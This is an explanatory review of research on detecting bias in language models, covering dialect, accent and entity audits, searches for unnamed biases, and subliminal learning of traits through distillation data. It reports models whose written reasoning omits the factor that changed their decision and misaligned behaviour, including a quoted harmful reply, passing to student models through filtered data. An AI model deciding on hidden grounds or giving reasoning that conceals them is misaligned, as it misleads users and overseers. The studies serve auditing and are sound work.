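Many people never state their race to a chatbot, but the way they write can suggest it. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave models content in African American English and in Standard American English, then compared the traits, jobs and verdicts the models assigned to the writers. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models described African Americans comparatively positively when the text named them as a group, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested race. The difference was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Keita and colleagues add that the models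 suggested less prestigious jobs for writers of African American English.

Differences in how models judge these dialects could reflect race, prestige or both. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that adds Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerians speak both, so a difference in how models judge those two is hard to attribute to race alone. The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

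Orji is right that any difference must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. But changing the dialect also changes a sentence's length and how often a model has seen similar wording. As with rare names, a model could respond to unfamiliar text without associating it with a particular group.

Haq and Saldías compared dialect with stated identity. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard American English, with no stated identity.

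Stating a Black identity increased refusals and made the answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Using a dialect reduced refusals almost to zero and made the answers slightly more similar to that text, but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. This unequal treatment differs from that in the *Nature* study because the dialect speakers got more answers but less protection from hostile content.

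The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the stated-identity prompts included the user's sex and job and the dialect prompts didn't, so the two sets differed in more than how they signalled race. Second, a language model produced the dialect prompts by paraphrasing, and the researchers checked them against linguistic descriptions. The one for African American English begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which some speakers might consider a caricature. The researchers accept that their results concern how models respond to dialect signals, not natural speech. They argue that if native speakers had written freely, the wording would have varied in ways the researchers couldn't control.

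### The same words in another accent

Models that take speech as input can respond to a speaker's accent even when the words are the same. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six accents. The models were about equally polite to everyone, and 88% of comparisons of respectfulness were ties. Their advice varied more in how helpful it was. For LFM2-Audio, the average score was 0.59 points higher for a southern British accent than for an eastern European one, while Qwen3-Omni's scores differed by only 0.14 points between accents. The evidence isn't very strong, because when a language model ranked the answers from best to worst, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

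Voice cloning keeps the words and delivery the same, but cloned speech may not sound like real people. *VIBE* (2026) used real recordings and repeated its accent test on a second collection with different speakers and sentences. Models that were more biased on the first collection tended to be more biased on the second (a rank correlation of 0.76). The second collection has only 24 speakers, so some of the difference attributed to an accent could come from one person's voice. The bias was greatest when models gave advice (an average score of 8.25) and smallest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97).

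*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine models were relatively robust to demographic factors but highly sensitive to the language of a question and the order of the possible answers. A tester who changes both the accent and the order of the answers could therefore mistake the effect of the order for bias against a group.

### Swapping politicians, countries and companies

Matched inputs can also reveal preferences unrelated to an applicant's race or sex. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries in sentences that contained enough information to determine the answer. One sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims did not hold up when partners asked for proof. The model should rate the plan's author as not credible, whether the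 author is Sweden or Algeria.

The audit used 16 models, three languages and four ways of wording the request, which gave about 1.9 billion data points. For each sentence, it calculated how favourable the model's answer was with one name and compared this with the average for all the names:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here *s* is the sentence's score with that name, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores across all the names. Averaging δ over many sentences gives the bias for or against that name.

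Models tended to favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, Western and wealthier countries over those of the Global South, and Western companies over others. They rated defence and pharmaceutical companies less favourably. Asking in Chinese or Russian did not remove the preference for the West. Larger models were more biased, and instruction-tuned models were less so.

Like WEAT's effect size, δ doesn't measure how large the differences are. Scores of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 for three countries give the same values of δ as scores of −0.801, −0.800 and −0.799, although the model treats the countries almost identically in the second case. Even a reliable ranking doesn't show how often changing a name would change a decision, and more data doesn't fix that.

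GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, so Elbouanani and colleagues checked whether real text gave similar results. They took news articles, tweets and other sources, replaced the names in the same way, and recalculated the bias scores. For Llama-3-70B, the correlation between the scores from real and artificial text ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across five comparisons and three languages. This is good evidence against the objection that artificial prompts reveal only artificial biases, at least for short classification tasks. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.1 had also rewritten real sentences that contained details such as a politician's gender or policies.

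### Describing a person without naming the group

A model may have learned to answer carefully when a question contains the word "Muslim" or a name like Mohammed. Vedula and colleagues tested this with ImplicitBBQ, a new version of the BBQ benchmark, whose questions a model often can't answer from the information given. ImplicitBBQ calls people "Person A" and "Person B" and adds a cue about each, such as having wrinkles or praying namaz. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer when the question used "Muslim" or "Mohammed", but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day.

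The researchers collected 140 possible cues from a database of common associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each cue suggested. They kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed. None of the cues for race passed, so the benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, class and caste. They also removed questions that a cue could help answer. For example, a cue for old age that involves walking can't appear with a question about who walks faster.

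One study tested 11 models on about 8,000 unanswerable questions that hinted at a person's group through cues. In the open models, bias was more than six times as high with these cues as when the question named the group. Bias was highest for caste and lowest for gender. Step-by-step reasoning and instructions to avoid bias made little difference. Showing a model some worked examples reduced the bias by 79%, but bias about caste was still four times that of any other category.

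A model might use the cues only because it has nothing else to go on, and might pick someone at random if the cues meant nothing. To measure this, the benchmark includes two controls, one with statements such as "Person A has a blue pen" and one with no such statements. A harder problem is that some cues could reasonably affect an answer even without a stereotype. For example, one cue for being poor is that the person is homeless, which is relevant to a question about their circumstances. The filtering should have removed the clearest cases, but it relied on the researchers' judgement.

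### From the answer back to the training data

A matched-input test can show that a name or dialect changed a model's answer, but not where the model learned to respond to it. For example, it seems unlikely that the newer models simply copied their preference for Black and female names from records of human hiring, because field experiments have repeatedly found that employers favour white applicants. Later training is a more likely source, and the comparison of models before and after instruction tuning shows that this stage can change a bias. But different models also have different pretraining data, which could also explain the preference.

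There is evidence of dialect skew at several stages of model development. *Data Caricatures* found that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language, and Haq and Saldías cite estimates that it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. They also cite a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in this variety and often preferred the mainstream version. A model trained on such data and then adjusted with such a reward model could well judge dialect speakers more harshly. Confirming this would require retraining the model with only one stage changed, as Yahia and colleagues did with training text, and then testing it again on the same matched inputs.

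## Searching for biases nobody has named

Matched-input tests, WEAT and comparisons of error rates all require the tester to decide in advance what to check, whether a name, a list of words or a group of people. Testing everything soon requires more comparisons than the data can support.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that a model makes mistakes on 1% of one group and 2% of another. A standard formula gives the number of cases that a tester needs from each group to tell the two rates apart:

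n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The answer is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per group. Large gaps need far fewer cases, only a couple of dozen per group for error rates of 2% and 30%.

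As with the job applications, ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combined groups. Collecting 2,300 cases from each would take about 2.4 million cases, even if every group were equally common. If the tester also checks broader groups, such as disabled women of any age, each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, and the number of groups rises to 59,048.

### Searching through combined groups

Checking one attribute at a time is much cheaper, but it can miss everything. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a program that accepts only the black men and the white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, so it passes a check by race and a check by sex. It also rejects every black woman. (*Gender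 Shades* found a real gap by crossing skin type with gender, but Buolamwini and Gebru already knew which two attributes to cross.)

Kearns and colleagues propose a standard that applies to every group in a large class at once. For each group, the following product must not exceed a chosen limit, γ:

group's share of the population × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

For the black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Because multiplying by the group's size makes chance differences in tiny groups hardly count, the number of cases required grows roughly in line with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups. But the standard also tolerates very harsh treatment of small groups. If a program accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, the product is only 0.005, the same as for a gap of one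 percentage point that affects half the population.

Even with enough data, somebody has to find the worst-treated group. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a prediction problem. Suppose a learning algorithm tries to predict the program's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If it can beat a constant guess, the program must be treating the people the algorithm singles out differently from everyone else. In the example, the rule "reject black women and accept everyone else" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

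Computer scientists call this problem weak agnostic learning, and they have strong theoretical reasons to think that no fast method can solve it in every case, even for groups as simple as "black and female and over 40". If so, no fast audit can guarantee to find every violation among such groups. With ten attributes this hardly matters, because a computer can check all 59,048 groups one by one. With 40 attributes, there are about a trillion groups defined by all 40, and many more defined by fewer.

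The proof concerns the worst case, and real data is often easier. Methods such as logistic regression regularly do well on learning problems that are hard in theory, so they can do well at auditing too. Kearns and colleagues designed their practical search as a game between two programs. The Auditor uses a quick regression to find a group the model treats badly, the Learner adjusts the model to treat that group better, and the Auditor searches again. They tested it on a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. The resulting models had roughly equal false positive rates across the groups in the class, and their predictions were still somewhat useful.

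If the Auditor finds a badly treated group, anyone can confirm the result by counting, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out such a group. A group that the Auditor finds may also be hard to explain, since it can consist of everyone whose weighted total of 18 attributes exceeds some cut-off.

The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes.

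### Grouping a model's errors

This kind of search needs a table of attributes, which a collection of photographs or X-rays usually lacks. An alternative is to look for what the model's mistakes have in common. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they tend to miss patients without a drain, including those who haven't been treated yet. Comparing columns won't reveal this if the records don't mention drains.

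*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) automated the search in three steps. It first turns every picture into a vector, using a model such as CLIP that represents pictures and text in the same space. It then groups pictures that have similar vectors, the same correct label and the same prediction. One group might be similar-looking X-rays that the model being tested wrongly called healthy. Finally, to describe each group, it averages the group's vectors, subtracts the average for the most common class in the group, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder.

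To test this, the researchers set up 1,235 tests in which they already knew a group that the model handled badly. In some, the group was rare in the training data. In others, many of its labels were wrong, or the model could rely on a shortcut. Domino found the right group in 36% of the tests, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, Domino ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and in the top ten about half the time.

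Domino therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses, and the weaknesses in the test may have been easier to find than real ones because every group had a name in the dataset. When a weakness came from a shortcut, the much cruder method of separating false positives from false negatives worked better than Domino's way of grouping. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. They add that the image-and-text model learned from web data and may have its own biases, which could make some groups harder to find.

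Error grouping also relies on the labels to determine what counts as an error. With the hospital software that predicted costs, it would have missed the sicker Black patients because the software predicted their costs correctly.

### Having a language model propose the suspects

A language model can suggest possible biases much faster than a person can. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this to look for influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Their system works as follows:

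1. It sorts a set of inputs, such as loan applications, into ten clusters and takes three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and suggests what might affect the outcome.
3. For each suggestion, a language model rewrites other inputs in two versions, one that strengthens the feature and one that removes it.
4. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the changed decisions mostly go one way.
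5. The system drops any feature that the written reasoning gives as a factor in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

The researchers could test each suggestion on between 766 and 2,500 inputs, depending on the task, and they corrected strictly for the number of suggestions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every gender bias the system reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. This agrees with what Karvonen and Marks had found by hand with the same résumés.

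The system also found biases that the earlier work had not considered. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention any language. In loan decisions, both Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone. Those two models and Gemini also favoured applications that showed signs of good English. All the reported effects were small, at 6 percentage points or less.

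The model's written reasoning could be misleading. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Claude treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without giving religion as a reason in either. Across the test, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

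A model can look less biased on this test just because its reasoning mentions more. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions, partly because its reasoning often discussed applicants' backgrounds. It discussed one feature related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The filter counts even a remark that someone's background is irrelevant as a mention, so it can discard a feature that did affect the decision.

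To check their system, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a Gemma model to favour or penalise particular features. The system detected 34 of 40 such biases and always got the direction right. That is a good result, although planted biases are easier to find. In the main results, only 67% of the reported biases had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. That is surprisingly few after such a strict correction, so the tests for the weaker ones need repeating.

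The system can test only the possible biases that the language model generates. It can also flag a reasonable criterion that was merely missing from the reasoning, so somebody still has to judge whether, say, a preference for formal writing is unfair to borrowers.

Related systems search for biases in other kinds of output. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) extracts associations from free text, where a tester might not know what to look for. It found links between "Asian" and struggling to communicate, and between "Black" and being a successful entrepreneur. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for unknown biases in language models that grade other models' answers. Its findings became the basis for a harder benchmark, on which even powerful models made many errors.

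### Describing what raters prefer

The same idea applies to the ratings behind reward models, which record raters' choices without their reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) was an early attempt to infer those reasons by prompting a language model to write principles that would explain the choices.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) took a more statistical approach. The researchers turned both answers in each pair into vectors and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference using 32 features, with about four active for any one pair. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from examples, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers measured how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

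Across five of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, raters in different datasets often had opposite preferences. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, but hurt it in a dataset called HH-RLHF. On LMArena, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the pairs that showed this most strongly, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues report that *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed this pattern.

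Because each feature points to particular examples, the researchers could test how those examples affect a model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, still below half but above the 25% expected from guessing, and its other scores barely changed. Changing the labels and measuring the effect gives much better evidence about the training data than a correlation would.

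An accurate description of a bias can still mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalise answers for emphasising sustainability even when it is relevant.

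Other researchers start from a finished reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for 50 pairs of scores, tested them by altering the answers, and found six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training on data designed to counter the patterns improved three reward models' results on two tests of bias. *One Bias After Another* also found that reward models favoured the styles of particular language models and that the order of the answers affected them.

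### An atlas of everyday decisions

Most searches still begin with a task that somebody already considers risky, such as hiring or lending. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, instead took their tasks from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies people's daily activities. They chose 268 activities and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, for a total of 804 combinations.

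For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable choices and no hint of the group being tested. It also invented 20 people, or personas, for each group, such as 20 Native Americans or 20 moderates. The model then played each persona and made the choice. The researchers measured the gap between the two groups that differed most:

gap = highest group's rate of choosing an action − lowest group's rate

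They kept 506 cases with a statistically significant gap, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories. The table shows six of these cases. The last column gives each case's rank when members of the public later judged which of 306 cases most needed a review.

| Situation | Choice | Largest contrast | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview | Join other applicants' conversation | 13 of 20 Pacific Islander personas, no white or Asian ones | 1 |
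| Painful rash | Book a clinic through an app | 18 of 20 Asian personas, no Pacific Islander or Native American ones | 12 |
| Stranger trying the front door | Set off a siren | 16 of 20 female personas, 3 of 20 male ones | 29 |
| Census reminder | Respond online | 5 of 20 very conservative personas, everyone else | 41 |
| Name tags at a class | Make one's own | All 20 non-binary personas, 10 of 20 male ones | 276 |
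| Bedtime story | Read the extra page | 17 of 20 very conservative personas, 8 of 20 liberal ones | 306 |

Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations. Very conservative personas tended to choose paper over digital options, and non-binary personas tended to choose privacy. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, which is a stereotype regardless of what they chose.

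Alexander and colleagues say that the atlas is not an estimate of prevalence, so the 506 successes among 804 pairings don't show that 63% of everyday decisions are biased. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to write scenarios in which a model's assumptions about a group might show. If a scenario produced no significant gap, GPT-5.4 received the result and wrote another, with up to three attempts in all. The researchers didn't adjust the p-values for these repeated attempts. With three tries at the 5% level, up to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the pairings (about 115) could succeed by chance alone. Chance can't account for all 506, but the total reflects how hard the researchers searched as well as how common the bias is.

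The groups were also small. By the earlier formula, if one group of 20 has a rate of 50%, a second group of 20 must have a rate of about 88% or more for the test to reliably tell them apart, so the search was much better at finding extreme differences than modest ones.

The researchers repeated the 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups came out in a broadly similar order in 92.8% of cases with Gemini and 94.1% with Qwen, so most of the gaps are unlikely to be flukes of one model. But both models used personas written by GPT-5.4, which had been instructed to include how the person would approach the question at issue in the scenario. A persona's description could therefore have largely settled the choice in advance. If so, the stereotype came from GPT-5.4's writing, and the other two models were only following it.

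### Which cases people thought mattered

To decide what to investigate first, the researchers showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which deserved priority, collecting 8,010 choices. When two people judged the same pair, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The participants' combined choices still clearly separated 70 cases from the rest, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

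The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. The size of the gap mattered for political ideology but not for race or gender. People gave more weight to cases with serious consequences and to cases where a whole group acted alike. Cases about gender identity ranked lowest overall, even when every non-binary persona made the same choice.

The written explanations suggest why some stereotypes escaped notice. Although the instructions said that the choices came from AI simulations, many participants judged them as claims about real people. They tended to dismiss gaps that matched familiar stereotypes, because these seemed realistic, and to see departures from the stereotypes as errors. One participant objected that the siren case made women look scared of anyone at the door, but another wrote that "it definitely fits" for a woman to use the siren. When male personas called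 caregivers more often than female ones did, a participant thought the numbers were wrong, reasoning that women are more attentive to children.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 88 participants gave usable explanations, covering 102 of the cases, and people don't always know why they chose something. The researchers don't claim to have established why the gender cases ranked low. They recommend recruiting people from the groups concerned and recording disagreements, since a majority ranking can hide an objection that only a few people are able to make.

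### Bias bounties

Those participants could only choose between cases that GPT-5.4 had written. In a bias bounty, members of the public decide what to test. The name comes from the bounties that technology companies pay to people who report security flaws.

Twitter launched what it called the industry's first such contest on 30 July 2021, according to Tech Brew (2021). Entrants received the code for the model that chose how to crop pictures on the site. Twitter had already confirmed that it had racial and gender biases and had begun to phase it out. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes what the entrants added:

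- The winner altered faces and showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones.
- The second-placed entry found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs. It also examined pictures that included people with disabilities.
- The third found a preference for English over Arabic script in memes.
- Another entry showed that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin.

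Few auditors would have listed Arabic memes or emojis among the things to test. Several entrants also found similar problems independently, which is some evidence that the results were real. Twitter said that such biases often come from the training data and that design decisions can amplify them. In this case, the training data recorded where people's eyes moved when they looked at pictures.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the contest's openness but objected that the cropping model was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already test it, though awkwardly, by posting pictures from a dummy account. The criticism is fair, because a company that chooses which model to open to testing can choose one it is about to retire.

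Later bounties have extended the approach to generative models, and so have red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Researchers have also built tools that help ordinary users run their own audits. Alexander and colleagues hope to open their atlas to the public in a similar way, so that anyone can browse the cases, compare models and report what looks wrong.

### Confirming a discovery on fresh data

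Some of the groups in a wide search will look badly treated by chance, as with the hundreds of job positions at pymetrics. Suppose a model makes mistakes on exactly 5% of every group, and a tester examines 100 people from each of 1,024 groups. About four groups will show an error rate of 12% or more. If the tester reports only those four, the model will look badly biased.

The remedy is to identify suspect groups in one set of data and test them in another. In the example, the four groups' error rates would fall back to about 5% among new people, while a group for which the model really was less accurate would still have a high error rate. The second test also needs much less correction, because it involves four comparisons instead of 1,024. Kearns and colleagues point out that without a safeguard like this, anyone could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it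 got wrong, since its error rate for that group is 100%.

Several of these searches use separate data to find possible biases and to test them. Domino forms its groups on one part of the dataset and scores them on another. Movva and colleagues kept a feature's description only if it correctly predicted the feature in pairs not used to write it. Arcuschin and colleagues' system takes its suggestions from 30 inputs and tests them on hundreds or thousands.

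Testing on new data from the same source can rule out chance, but not a quirk of the source. Arcuschin and colleagues found the preferences for women and minorities in all three tasks, but the newly discovered preferences, for Spanish, good English and formal writing, did not appear consistently across tasks. These may be real but limited to particular decisions, in which case a bank would learn little about its loan decisions from the hiring result.

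The atlas has had no comparable test, because the repeats with other models reused the scenarios and personas. A stricter check would keep the 506 scenarios, have a different model or human writers create new personas without seeing the question, and run each scenario once. Some of the gaps would probably shrink, since the researchers selected them for being large. Any remaining gaps would be better evidence of the assumptions the models have learned about each group.

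## Traits passed on through data that looks neutral

In the atlas of everyday decisions, GPT-5.4's assumptions may have reached two other models through the personas it wrote. A model's writing can have a more lasting effect when developers use it as training data, as they increasingly do. They also use models to filter web text and to choose between answers for other models to learn from. They often do this to save money, because a small model that imitates a large one can do much of the same work for less.

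The model that supplies the examples is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The student normally starts as a base model with general abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it imitates the teacher. Developers call this distillation, and *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that it was an important part of training DeepSeek's language model.

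Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that deleting every example that shows a teacher model's unwanted trait may not stop a student model from picking up the trait from the remaining data.

### A preference for owls

The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained more than numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model but was not given the instruction about owls. They then asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

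*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Fine-tuning on thousands of number lists could by itself change a model's answers about animals, but the control students also trained on number lists, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

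The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems instead of number lists, and it extended beyond harmless preferences. One teacher had been trained to write insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Students trained on its numbers also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on its mathematical reasoning did too, even after a filter had kept only correct answers and unobjectionable reasoning, but control students did not. The Live Science headline *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes one student's reply to a user who was fed up with their husband.

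The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved model. The same list of numbers could therefore bias one model and be harmless for another, which suggests that the numbers did not encode "owl" in a way that any capable student could learn.

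### Why imitating the numbers can copy the preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In an invented example, a tiny model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its number output is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* to 0.1, which also raises the number output to 0.1.

The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match the teacher's number output. Each weight affects that output equally, so training raises both to 0.05. The student's numbers now match the teacher's, but its preference for owls has also risen to 0.05.

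Now suppose the student has a different base model, whose number output is *b* − *a*. Training it to output 0.1 raises *b* to 0.05 and lowers *a* to −0.05. The numbers match again, but the preference for owls has fallen.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting point, and let J record how strongly each weight affects each output that the student imitates. If the student minimises its squared error, its first step is:

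step = η JᵀJΔ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, the student's step can't weaken that trait and will usually strengthen it.

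The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from identical weights and that training changes each model's weights very little. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reading it as a result about weights near the starting point. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and the theorem doesn't predict how strong the trait will become. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover the owl teacher, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

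Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the argument over many training steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

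They then repeated the training, but removed from each step any part that would also have improved digit recognition. The student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, at least in small networks. This method has limited use as a remedy because it requires knowing the trait and having data to measure it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the mathematics to many training steps and predict that more spare outputs will carry more of the teacher's ability. Their experiments confirmed this prediction.

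*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for teachers that only have an instruction. The team averaged a model's internal values with and without the instruction to love an animal, then subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector (Karvonen and Marks found their direction for race in a similar way). When the team added this vector to an uninstructed model as it wrote numbers, the numbers passed on the preference. Removing the vector from an instructed teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer.

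The explanation also helps predict which traits will spread. For four of the 16 animals tested in one model, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector never produced the preference. None of those four preferences passed to a student.

### The dispute over LoRA

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition:

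W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. Their width, *r*, is called the rank, and α controls the size of the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends entirely on LoRA fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. Before training, Qwen mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers about animals. After training with LoRA, it did so in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. Preferences for other animals peaked at different ranks, but full fine-tuning passed on none of the preferences. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

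The original study leaves the question open. Its strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, and its students based on open models used LoRA at rank 8. The digit experiment is a better counterexample because its network learned without LoRA, but that network is very different from a language model.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied more directly in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one under their version of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference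 strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was less effective than adding new examples.

Two other studies support the reply. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer under full fine-tuning in a much smaller language model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated more cat images than the original model did.

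So the effect doesn't require LoRA, and "artifact" was too strong a word, but Nief and colleagues were right that the effect is fragile. Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, excluding rates that made its writing incoherent. That is a good way to show that transfer is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would happen with settings a developer chose for other reasons.

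The reply also does not address Nief and colleagues' finding that the trait can depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" that chat models usually receive. The rank-8 student mentioned cats in 39.0% of answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 2.6% without it. Feng and colleagues kept the prompt the same throughout.

### Teachers and students with different base models

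Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely have produced successes in more than about 5% of runs in any row.

| Teacher and student | Successes | Median rise in the successful runs, percentage points |
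|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect was usually much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

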